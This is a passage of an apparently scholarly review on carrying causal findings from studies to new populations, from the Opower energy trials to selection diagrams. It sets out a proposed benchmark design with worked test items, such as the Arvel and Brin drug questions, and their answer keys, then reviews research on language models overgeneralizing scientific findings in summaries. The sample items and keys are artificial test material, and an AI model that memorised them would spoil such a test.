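The experiment also doesn't show that governments can't run such programs. It also varied the teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the schools' management committees were trained to oversee them. When results from both managers were pooled, the combination of higher pay and training raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations. Some versions also worked under government management, though the national program didn't adopt them. These comparisons are weak because some of the groups contained only four schools.

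### Which sites take part in research

Researchers can sometimes randomize who runs a program but can rarely randomize which places take part in a study. Allcott used Opower's energy reports to measure how much this matters. By February 2013 the company had run 111 randomized trials with 58 American utilities, covering 8.6 million households. The reports had nearly the same design everywhere.

Allcott used household data from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101. The conditions were favorable, with half a million households at ten sites around the country. A linear model of how the effect varied with households' characteristics predicted that the reports would reduce electricity use by about 1.92%, and reweighting the households gave a prediction of 1.67%. The actual average was 1.26%. For a national program, errors of this size would overstate the first year's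 savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Adjusting for household characteristics didn't improve the prediction, and the linear adjustment made it worse. Homes with electric heating respond more strongly to the reports, and they were more common at the later sites (36%, compared with 12% at the first ten). The linear adjustment therefore raised the predicted effect, although the true effect at the later sites was lower.

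The early sites were unusual in ways that the household data didn't capture. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded to it more. Utilities also tended to start with the customers who used the most electricity and include others later. Investor-owned utilities joined later on average, and the program had smaller effects at those utilities, perhaps because their customers trusted them less.

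Allcott uses this case to explain when it helps to repeat a study at more sites. Let τ_s(x) be the average effect at site s among people with characteristics x. To carry a result from one site to another, we have to assume that τ_s(x) is the same at both, which is rarely plausible. With many sites we can assume something weaker:

E[τ_s(x) | site studied] = E[τ_s(x) | site not studied]

The sites may now differ, as long as the differences average out. Choosing a large number of sites at random would ensure this, but adding more sites that volunteered to take part would not. Allcott doubts that even 111 trials are enough to predict the national effect without bias.

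Hospitals that take part in trials are also unusual. Allcott describes two large trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck, that admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use then nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

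Trials are still useful despite these limits. For the energy reports, randomized results from other sites predicted a site's effect more accurately than a non-experimental estimate from the site itself.

### Supporting factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's general explanation for failures like these is that causes seldom work alone. A match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen, and a social program likewise needs supporting factors. Breen and Pan cite her argument that causal estimates often depend on a wider context that the causal model leaves out.

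A simple equation shows the difficulty:

outcome = w × treatment + everything else

Here w stands for the supporting factors. A randomized trial estimates the average of w among its participants, but it doesn't show what w consists of or whether w is present elsewhere. In Kenya, part of w may have been the teachers' belief that good work would keep them employed. Cartwright's best-known example is a nutrition program in Tamil Nadu that taught mothers to feed their children better. A similar program in Bangladesh had little effect, partly because husbands and mothers-in-law often controlled the family's food. Cartwright concludes that a trial shows a program works somewhere, and that people elsewhere need further evidence before expecting it to work for them.

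Supporting factors are effect modifiers under another name. If they vary within the study and the researchers measured them, reweighting can account for them, and a selection diagram can represent them like any other variable. But these methods only help with factors that somebody has thought of, and identifying a factor, such as who controls the food in a Bangladeshi household, is harder than adjusting for it.

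Another reply is that experiments can investigate the supporting factors themselves. Bold and colleagues make this argument about their own study, which randomized who managed the program because they suspected it mattered. The people who run a program can also supply a missing factor, for example by paying teachers on time. In *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, Williams therefore treats predicting a policy's effect in a new place and adapting the policy to that place as parts of the same problem.

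Demanding a complete list of supporting factors before applying any result would also be a mistake. All 111 estimates for the energy reports were positive, and according to the GRADE guidance, the relative effects of medical treatments seldom differ between kinds of patient. Cartwright's argument matters most for programs that depend on institutions and on what people believe about them, as the contract teacher program did, and less for a drug that works through biology nearly everyone shares.

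### The extrapolator's circle

Checking whether the supporting factors are present means studying the target, which raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). We extrapolate from a study because we can't measure the effect in the target directly. To justify the extrapolation, we have to show that the target resembles the study in the ways that matter. But if we knew enough about the target to show this, we might already know the effect there and not need the study.

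Steel answers that a partial comparison can be enough. If a cause works through a series of steps, researchers need to compare the study and the target only at the steps where they are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers can't give it to people, but they can compare how the livers of the three species process it. Humans resemble rats more than mice at the steps where the two animals differ, which is a reason to extrapolate from rats. This reasoning can fail if researchers don't know about an important step.

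The transport formulas avoid the problem in a similar way. In the earlier example, the health service could learn people's ages without knowing anything about the drug's effect on them, so the trial supplied information the service lacked.

But data on ages are no evidence that people of the same age respond alike in both populations. Evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as biology or trials in other populations. The circle is therefore a reason to ask what evidence supports the assumption in each case, but not a reason to reject extrapolation in general.

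### Units, treatments, outcomes and contexts

Egami and Hartman's framework treats differences in people, doses, measurements and places as four versions of one problem. They write a unit's outcome as Y(t, c), where t is the treatment and c is the context, meaning the place and time. The effect that someone wants to know is the average of Y\*(t\* = 1, c\*) − Y\*(t\* = 0, c\*) in the target population, where each asterisk marks something that may differ from the study. Each kind of difference requires its own assumption:

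| What differs | Assumption needed to carry over the size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Units | Among units with the same measured characteristics, being in the study is unrelated to the size of the effect |
| Treatments | The tested treatment and the target treatment have the same average effect |
| Outcomes | The treatment has the same average effect on the measured outcome and the target outcome |
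| Contexts | The context changes the effect only through characteristics that the researchers have measured |

Whether a characteristic belongs to the units or the context depends on the data. Egami and Hartman imagine an experiment on voter turnout in a Florida district where one party always wins. If researchers want to apply the result to a closely contested district, competitiveness belongs to the context, because it doesn't vary within the study. If the experiment had covered the whole state, with both kinds of district, competitiveness would belong to the units, and the researchers could reweight by it.

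Egami and Hartman provide estimators for differences in units and contexts that build on weighting and outcome models. For differences in treatments and outcomes, they say no general method avoids very strong assumptions. They advise researchers to design experiments with treatments and measurements as close as possible to the real target. For the drug, this means including a 40 mg group if doctors are likely to prescribe that dose.

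When researchers can't carry over the size of an effect, they may still be able to carry over its sign, that is, whether the treatment helps or harms. They deliberately include several versions of the treatment, several outcomes or several places, and assume that the target effect lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. If all of those effects are positive, the target effect must be positive too.

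Because estimates are uncertain, Egami and Hartman also provide a test of how many effects are positive. Suppose an experiment measures three outcomes, and the p-values for a positive effect are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The test multiplies the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any result that is smaller than the one before it to match. This gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. At the usual threshold of 0.05, there is good evidence of a positive effect on at least two outcomes, but not on all three.

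The energy reports suit this approach well. Their effects ranged from 0.5% to 2.6%, so a utility considering them can be fairly confident of saving some electricity, even though the first ten trials gave a poor estimate of how much. The approach is riskier for the drug. Its effects at 10 and 20 mg were both positive, but if the second curve is right, 60 mg would lower the recovery rate by 6 points. That is far outside the range of the tested effects, and there is no sign of it in the trial's results.

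## Building test questions with known answers

The writer of a test question decides where two populations differ, which nobody knows for certain in a real study. The writer can therefore use the theory of transport to produce an answer key. They invent a causal model and a selection diagram, work out whether a result from one population carries over to the other, and describe the case in ordinary language for a language model to judge.

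No published benchmark appears to do this with selection diagrams. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) compares its benchmark with eight related ones and describes none of them as testing whether an effect carries over to another population. Researchers already generate causal models, turn them into stories, compute the answers and accept "cannot be determined" as correct, but only for one population at a time. The four-verdict key and its transport questions and scoring rules are a design derived from the theory.

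Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, come closest. Four of the 15 challenges in their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, concern external validity, and they simulate the data from known causal models. In the challenge on population differences, however, the model receives test scores from both populations and earns credit for comparing the two effects. It doesn't have to transfer a finding from one population to the other, because the data already include the target's outcomes. Another challenge, with patients aged 30 to 50 and 50 to 70, is about a drug's effect in, for example, a 65-year-old. Its rubric gives credit for steps such as splitting the data by age and recognizing that frailty matters, so the answer key is a list of good practices rather than a verdict computed from a diagram.

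### Four verdicts

A key for transport questions needs at least four verdicts:

- The result carries over unchanged.
- The result carries over after a stated adjustment, such as reweighting by age.
- The facts give only a range, or they give a number only under a named extra assumption.
- The facts do not determine the answer.

The line between the last two verdicts is partly conventional, because the effect on a yes-or-no outcome always has some range, even if it runs from −100 to 100 points. One workable rule is to use the third verdict when the range rules out either benefit or harm, or when the question names an assumption that would give an answer, and the fourth otherwise.

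A program can assign the verdicts by running a series of checks. It first generates a causal diagram with equations, adds selection nodes where the target's mechanisms differ, and chooses what the researchers measured in each place. It then checks whether the effect carries over without adjustment, which holds when the empty set is S-admissible. If not, it runs sID, an algorithm that finds a transport formula whenever one exists. If sID finds no formula, the program calculates bounds or looks for an answer under any extra assumption given in the question.

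The program also has the target's equations, so it can simulate an experiment there and confirm that the formula gives the true effect. When no formula exists, it can construct two models that fit all the data but give different effects, like the drug and coin models. It should discard any effect that a language model could calculate from the target's own records, without using the study. Bareinboim and Pearl call such effects trivially transportable.

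Leban and colleagues already do much of this for a single population. They sample a diagram, use existing software to decide whether the data determine the effect, and make abstaining the correct answer when the data don't.

### A matched pair

Two questions that differ in a single fact can show whether a model uses that fact. Both questions in this pair start the same way:

> Researchers in the town of Arvel randomly assigned 1,000 adults with a throat infection to a new drug or a placebo. Half had strain A of the bacterium and half had strain B. After a week, the drug had raised the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in patients with strain A and made no difference in those with strain B, so the average benefit was 10 points. Doctors in Brin want to give the same dose to all their adult patients with throat infections. Their test reports strain A in 70% of these patients. Nothing else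 that affects recovery differs between the towns. How much would the drug raise Brin's recovery rate after a week?

The first version adds that the 70% is higher than Arvel's figure only because strain A is more common in Brin. The selection node then points to the strain:

S → strain → recovery

The result carries over after reweighting by strain, and the key is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14 points.

The second version says that the 70% is higher only because Brin's test mistakes some strain B infections for strain A. Now the node points to the test result:

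S → test result ← strain → recovery

The true mix of strains is the same in both towns, so the result from one applies unchanged to the other, and the correct answer is 10 points. Reweighting by the test result would give 14, which is now wrong.

A model that always reweights would answer 14 both times, and a model that always copies the trial's figure would answer 10 both times. Each would get half of the questions right but never both questions in a pair, so counting complete pairs is better than counting single answers.

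Two further versions of the story produce the remaining verdicts:

| What the question says about the 70% | Verdict | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Strain A is more common in Brin | Carries over after adjustment | 14 points |
| The test mistakes some strain B for strain A | Carries over unchanged | 10 points |
| The test never misses strain A but may mistake strain B for it, and nobody knows how often | Only a range | 0 to 14 points |
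| The test also counts strain C, which no patient in Arvel had, as strain A, and nobody knows how common it is | Not determined | None |

In the third version, the true share of strain A could be anything from 0% to 70%. In the last, the trial provides no evidence on whether the drug would help or harm patients with strain C.

### Turning a diagram into a story

A missing selection node in a diagram means that a mechanism is the same in both populations, but a story that mentions no difference doesn't rule one out. If the question about Brin omitted the sentence "Nothing else that affects recovery differs between the towns", a careful reader could reply that the answer isn't determined, and the answer key would be wrong. The writer therefore has to say explicitly which mechanisms are the same, which makes the story less natural.

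Language models usually write the stories, so somebody has to check that each story matches its diagram. Leban and colleagues separately audit the variable names and the finished text. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) write their causal models as computer programs and translate them into ordinary language. They then translate the text back into a program and check that it behaves like the original. This catches many errors, but it would miss a phrase that the translator misreads the same way in both directions.

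The system in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) poses the same causal question in symbols, code and prose. The same could be done for Brin. If a model answers correctly from the diagram but not from the story, it has probably misread the story. If it fails on both, it has trouble with the reasoning.

### Dose and setting items

Suppose the Arvel trial had tested two doses, and that 100 mg raised the recovery rate by 6 points and 200 mg raised it by 10. Brin's patients are just like Arvel's, and Brin's doctors ask what 300 mg would do.

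The answer can't be determined without more facts. The question could add the two assumptions used earlier to bound the benefit of the 40 mg dose: a higher dose never does less good, and returns diminish. The benefit at 300 mg would then be between 10 and 14 points. This answer key depends on the assumed shape of the dose curve, not on a selection diagram.

The test should also include a question about a dose between the two, such as 150 mg. Under the same assumptions, the benefit at that dose is between 8 and 9 points. Without such questions, a model could score well by refusing to answer whenever the trial hadn't tested the dose.

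A setting item might go like this. In an experiment, a charity's tutoring program raised the pass rate at 100 schools by 8 percentage points, and its tutors gave 90% of the planned lessons. The government will take over the program at the same schools, and its tutors will give 45% of them. The program helps only through the lessons given, and each lesson helps by the same amount.

The correct answer, 8 × 45/90 = 4 points, follows from the claim that the manager affects the result only through the number of lessons. Without that claim, the answer isn't determined, because the government's tutors might also teach better or worse.

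Real settings seldom come with such a claim. The experiment by Bold and colleagues with contract teachers in Kenya could still provide an answer key, because they randomized who managed the teachers. The key would rest on data from the target setting instead of a diagram, but a model might answer correctly just by recalling the paper.

### Telling one error from another

A single score doesn't show what went wrong. In the version where strain A is more common in Brin and the key is 14 points, a model could make at least five different errors:

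| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing a relevant difference | Answers 10 points and ignores the strains |
| Drawing the wrong diagram | Decides that Brin's test is faulty and answers 10 points |
| Reaching the wrong verdict | Sees that strain A is more common but says the benefit can't be determined |
| Miscalculating | Reweights by strain but arrives at 12 points |
| Wording the conclusion too broadly | Concludes that "the drug raises recovery by 14 points", without mentioning Brin, the dose or the week |

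The first two errors lead to the same number, so the grader also has to check the reasoning. But asking the model to list the differences between the towns would reveal that there are some. It is safer to record the model's answer to the open question first, then ask about the differences, the diagram and the calculation.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the research design separately from the estimate, using 174 questions from published papers and textbooks. The model tested named the right general strategy in 81% of cases but specified the whole design correctly in only 38%. The benchmark accepts any list of control variables that includes the necessary ones and none that would bias the estimate. A grader of transport questions could likewise accept any S-admissible set, which a program can test for.

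Formulas need similar treatment because the same formula can be written in many equivalent forms. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) asks models to write out the mechanisms of a hidden causal system, then runs those mechanisms and compares their behavior with the system's. A program could evaluate a proposed transport formula the same way.

The grader can distinguish a wrong diagram from a wrong verdict by computing the verdict that follows from the model's own diagram. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) uses a related check, which tests whether a model's final label follows from its reasoning and does not use the correct answer. Chang built it because models sometimes identified a problem such as confounding and then endorsed the claim anyway.

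Overly broad wording is the hardest error to score automatically, because the grader has to read a sentence. Du and colleagues use a language model to apply their rubrics. Its scores differed from human statisticians' scores by an average of 11% of the maximum, a sizable gap when no model they tested averaged above 45%. A checklist might work better, since the grader would only need to check whether the sentence names the right population, dose, outcome and time.

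### Overreach and underreach

A model can claim more than the key allows or less. What counts as each depends on the verdict:

| Correct verdict | Overreach | Underreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over unchanged | Not possible | Says the result doesn't apply |
| Carries over after adjustment | Uses the unadjusted figure | Says the result can't be used |
| Range, or extra assumption | Gives a single number and no assumption | Says nothing can be concluded |
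| Not determined | Gives an answer anyway | Not possible |

The two rates are then:

overreach rate = items with overreach / items where overreach is possible

underreach rate = items with underreach / items where underreach is possible

Some mistakes fit neither category. A model that answers 14 when Brin's test is faulty has made a needless adjustment, which the grader should record as a wrong diagram. Overly broad wording also gets its own score, because a correct verdict can still be worded too broadly.

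Suppose a test has 100 questions, 25 for each verdict, and a model answers every one by saying that the populations may differ and more research is needed. Its overreach rate is a perfect 0 out of 75, but its underreach rate is 75 out of 75. Overall accuracy can hide the underreach. The model gets 25% of the verdicts right on this test, but it would get 80% right if 80 of the 100 questions had no determinate answer.

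Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pair of rates for causal claims in general in *CausalT5k*. Utility is the share of valid claims that a model accepts, and Safety is the share of invalid claims that it rejects. One older model scored 96% on Safety and 40% on Utility, so the always-hedging model exaggerates a real pattern. Low Utility corresponds to underreach and low Safety to overreach, but only roughly, because the paper's 18 types of case mostly concern whether a study shows causation at all. The type closest to a question of scope is an unrepresentative sample.

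Geng and colleagues also set a standard for refusals that a transport test could adopt. A model has to identify the specific problem, name the missing information that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the claim until it has that information. In the version with strain C, a model would have to ask how common the strain is and how the drug affects it. Answering "more research is needed" would score zero, so the model that always hedges would get 0% instead of 25%.

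### Assumptions, memory and hints

A computed answer key is correct only under the assumptions in the question. A doctor might object that patients in Brin could be frailer, even though the question says that nothing else differs. That would be a good objection in a hospital, but it gets no credit on the test. The test therefore measures whether a model reasons correctly from given assumptions, not whether it can tell which assumptions are plausible. A developer who relied on it too heavily might end up with a model that accepts any assumption it is given.

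The answer key can also be wrong if the story is faulty. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 39 datasets and tasks and found some whose supposedly correct answers seemed wrong, and others with options so poor that even people would struggle to choose. Checking helps but leaves some errors. After several rounds of review by people and models, Geng and colleagues put the structural correctness of their cases at 94%. At that error rate, a difference of a few points between two good models means little.

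Yang and colleagues complain mainly that models can answer many causal questions from memory. They cite experiments showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized much or all of a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs. They also doubt that telling a model to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world makes it do so. They recommend that benchmarks involve interventions or counterfactuals, leave answers open-ended, allow the writer to add complications gradually, and use fictional or uninformative content that a model can't look up.

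Generated questions can meet all four recommendations. A program can produce new towns and new strains for every test, and can add more variables and selection nodes to make the questions harder. The questions needn't be multiple choice, because the model can answer freely without seeing the four verdicts, and the grader can then assign its answer to one of them. Grading is less convenient this way than with a fixed format. For example, one question in CausalDS lists "non_id" among the permitted answers, which makes grading simple but reveals to the model that there may be no answer.

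Invented stories can still trigger a model's beliefs about the real world. Du and colleagues gave three models identical data about a drink and changed only its name, from "HealthPlus" to "UltraSugar", and two of the models switched their verdict from beneficial to harmful. Astorga and colleagues avoid this by naming variables with meaningless four-letter strings. But judging the scope of real evidence often requires background knowledge, such as how a drug works at high doses. A test that used only meaningless names would not measure how well models apply that knowledge, so it makes sense to use real terms in some questions and meaningless ones in others.

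Du and colleagues write each question at five levels of difficulty. In one question, the easiest version names the confounder and the method of adjustment, and the harder versions gradually remove this help. Anyone doing the same for a transport question has to distinguish hints from facts. "Consider whether the mix of strains differs" is a hint, so deleting it makes the question harder without changing the answer. The reason for the 70% is a fact, and deleting it changes the correct answer, so the program has to recompute the answer key.

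A difference between the towns can also be a hint. If the towns differ only when an adjustment is needed, a model can learn to adjust whenever it sees two different percentages. The faulty test in Brin guards against this, and irrelevant differences, such as eye color, would too.

### Expert keys for real cases

A real study has no generated model to consult, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence fits the question. Raters who use GRADE, the system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, routinely make such judgments. They can lower their certainty for five reasons, including indirectness. The review *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment* defines indirectness by how directly the evidence bears on the populations, interventions, comparators and outcomes of interest.

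A question writer could give a model a clinical question and a summary of the trials, ask whether any mismatch between them should lower confidence in the result, and use the raters' judgment as the answer key. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) similarly uses official evidence grades as labels to test 22 open-weight models, but those grades measure the strength of the evidence as a whole, not its fit to a particular population.

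Guidelines contain natural matched pairs, such as the World Health Organization's advice on COVID-19 antibodies before and after omicron, when only the virus had changed. A model may remember both recommendations, so the question writer would need to disguise the case.

GRADE ratings don't correspond exactly to the four verdicts. A rating of serious indirectness means that the raters have less confidence in the result, but it doesn't show whether reweighting would solve the problem or what the adjusted effect would be. An answer key based on these expert ratings can therefore test whether a model identifies a mismatch as important, but not whether it handles the mismatch correctly.

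It is also unclear how well raters agree. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), pairs of experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence in three systematic reviews. In a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, the two raters agreed about directness in only 41% of 51 assessments, because one rated everything as direct and the other did not. In the other two reviews, the raters agreed every time, but both must have given every item the same rating. Hartling and colleagues couldn't calculate kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, because it requires some variation in the ratings. The perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence that raters would agree on hard cases.

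These raters also didn't consider whether the patients in the trials matched the patients of interest. Guidance on this conflicted at the time, so they looked only at surrogate outcomes and whether the trials compared the treatments directly. Their figures therefore don't cover the kind of indirectness that matters most for questions about a new population.

A more recent review, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), reports kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00 (where 1 is perfect agreement) for three pairs of reviewers who rated overall certainty with GRADE. These figures don't show how often the reviewers agreed about indirectness, because two reviewers can agree that the certainty is low for different reasons.

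Anyone building an expert key would therefore have to measure agreement on population mismatch directly, by having several raters judge each case independently. Keeping only the cases on which they all agree would give a cleaner key but an easier test. Another option is to keep the disputed cases and record how the raters split. If four out of ten experts think a difference between populations doesn't matter, a grader shouldn't treat a model that agrees with them as simply wrong.

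## How language models restate the scope of published findings

Researchers test how a language model restates findings by giving it a published text, asking for a summary, and checking whether the summary's claims go beyond those in the text. Because they can compare the summary with its source, they do not need to invent a causal model or convene experts.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how ten models restate the scope of published findings. They collected 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts, half from general medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. They also collected 600 summaries of 100 full-length medical articles.

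They looked for three markers of a broad conclusion:

- A generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category of people or things, without a number or a word like "some". "Parental warmth is protective" is a generic.
- A result in the present tense. "The drug reduces pain" counts, while "the drug reduced pain" does not.
- A recommendation, such as advice to use a therapy when the source only described its results.

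A text counted as "generalized" if it contained at least one marker. Two coders classified the texts, and a third, who didn't know the source of the summaries, classified 100 texts independently. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so the coders applied the definitions consistently.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals, though the models differed widely. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% had generalized conclusions. The table gives the share of generalized summaries for three prompts. One only asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

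| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
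| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, after subtracting the original 20%. Nearly all the errors broadened the findings. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed 3.

Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 already contained a marker, which left little room for an increase. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, the count rose only to 91 for these abstracts, but from 20 to 50 for the medical ones. The evidence of broadening therefore comes almost entirely from medicine.

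The outputs of six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals. Those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not, but this doesn't show that they were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the share of generalized conclusions in the medical abstracts, and its overall difference from the originals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full-length articles with short summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts describe new research for clinicians. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of the proportions is smaller than the odds ratio. If 30% of the expert summaries were generalized, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that about 68% of the models' summaries were,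 a little over twice the share.

That figure combines three models with very different results. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its API, and about 29 for DeepSeek. The experts were also a demanding comparison, because they write for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press officers have stronger incentives to exaggerate.

### Asking for accuracy

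Overall, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 compared with the simple prompt (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). For the medical abstracts, the share of DeepSeek's summaries with generalized conclusions rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share was the exception, falling from 31% to 24%, but that difference is only seven summaries and could easily be chance.

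Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they say nobody has tested this. A simpler explanation is that the prompt contained a warning against inaccuracy but nothing about scope, and a present-tense conclusion isn't obviously inaccurate. This would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made things worse.

More specific instructions seem to work better. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied changes in expressed certainty, as when "may cause" becomes "causes". When they asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings, 27% of the paraphrases expressed more certainty than the original. Adding general instructions to keep the meaning and avoid unsupported content lowered this only slightly, to 25%. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty lowered it to 19%.

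With the instruction, the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, but about 40% of the paraphrases still changed the certainty. The instruction mostly corrected the average change in certainty, which doesn't help someone who reads a single summary.

The two studies' results differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims more certain. The studies measured different properties in different models, so both results could be correct, but the advice to use temperature 0 is hard to rely on.

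### Does a change of tense widen the scope?

Peters and Chin-Yee's measure depends heavily on tense. For the four older models, they report how many summaries became generalized and how many moved from past to present tense. The two numbers are identical for every model and prompt. The definitions make this almost automatic, because a generic has to be in the present tense. Many of these summaries also replaced a specific claim with a generic one, but none counted as generalized because of a generic or a recommendation alone.

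A change of tense can matter a lot or very little. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of one type than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not" significantly increase these heartbeats. Few readers would act differently because of this change.

LLaMA 3.3 70B made a more serious change to the findings of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The abstract reported that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. The model's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It dropped the dose, the duration, the comparison with placebo and the result for body mass index, and added a general statement about safety.

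Both summaries score the same on this measure. It would also miss some real losses of scope. For example, "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes" also leaves out the dose and duration, but it would count as restricted because the verb is in the past tense.

In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study measures fidelity to a text and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts are deliberately cautious, and authors routinely go further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means. On this view, some of the supposed errors are explanations that a summary should provide.

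Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this objection. They accept that broad claims are often justified and say they did not assess whether any particular claim was. They judge a summary against its source, because someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the source claimed. Researchers may also have avoided a broader conclusion because they lacked the evidence for it.

This defense works for the narrow claim that models misreport what papers say. A summary that attributes a conclusion to researchers who didn't draw it misreports the paper, even if the conclusion is true. Grawitch's point about abstracts is also weaker than it looks. Most of the multidisciplinary abstracts already contained generalized conclusions, and when the models summarized full articles, which have discussion sections, the odds of a generalized conclusion were still 6.7 times as high as in the articles.

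But Grawitch is right that the study can't show how often readers would form false beliefs. That depends on whether the broader claim is warranted, and judging this requires assumptions like those in a selection diagram.

### Newer models

All ten models are now old. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalization. Grawitch rightly calls this anecdotal, since it involved a single article.

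Belem and colleagues asked some newer models to rewrite scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of the findings more certain and 20% less certain. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 32% and 24%. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it, making 15% of the findings more certain and 31% less certain. Journalists' versions differed in certainty from the originals for only 24% of the same findings, although the journalists had other goals and may have had more information.

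A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged these changes. It tracked the average human judgment better than a typical person did, but people agreed with one another only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Small differences between models are therefore not very informative.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, counted changes of scope directly. They asked 14 models 222 clinical questions, gave them the relevant sections of medical guidelines, and required a word-for-word quotation in support of each claim. Another model then checked whether the quotations fully supported the claims and classified each shortfall. These are the results for four of the models:

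| Model | Claims with a quotation | Broader population | Stronger recommendation | Details missing from the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 527 | 9 | 14 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 645 | 9 | 40 | 347 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 9 | 33 | 118 |
| Kimi K3 | 647 | 11 | 29 | 387 |

These 14 models widened the population in fewer than 2% of claims, and none did so in more than 4%. These rates are far below those that Peters and Chin-Yee found, but the task was easier because the models had to find and copy the relevant words before the reader saw the claim. Guidelines also consist largely of recommendations in the present tense, so two of the three markers would hardly apply. Each faulty claim got only one label, so some claims that widened the population may have been labeled as missing details instead. Most of the missing details were in the guideline sections that the models had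 read, so the usual fault was an incomplete quotation rather than an invented fact.

Current models can still overstate what a paper covers. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models judged how closely published papers matched a proposed research question. Even when the question differed in several core parts from the paper it came from, the models called that paper a near match 48% of the time. But when asked to check papers separately, they rejected 31 of 34 such overstatements. The models could evidently recognize the differences but often failed to account for them when writing an answer.

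### How people and models interpret generics

Counting generics as broad claims makes sense only if readers take them that way. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 432 people, of whom 192 were laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 were experts with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and treated each model's results as 50 participants.

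Each person read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Six were generics, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Six were in the past tense, and six contained a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that". Different people saw the same conclusion in different forms. They rated how broadly each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to engage with it further, all on five-point scales.

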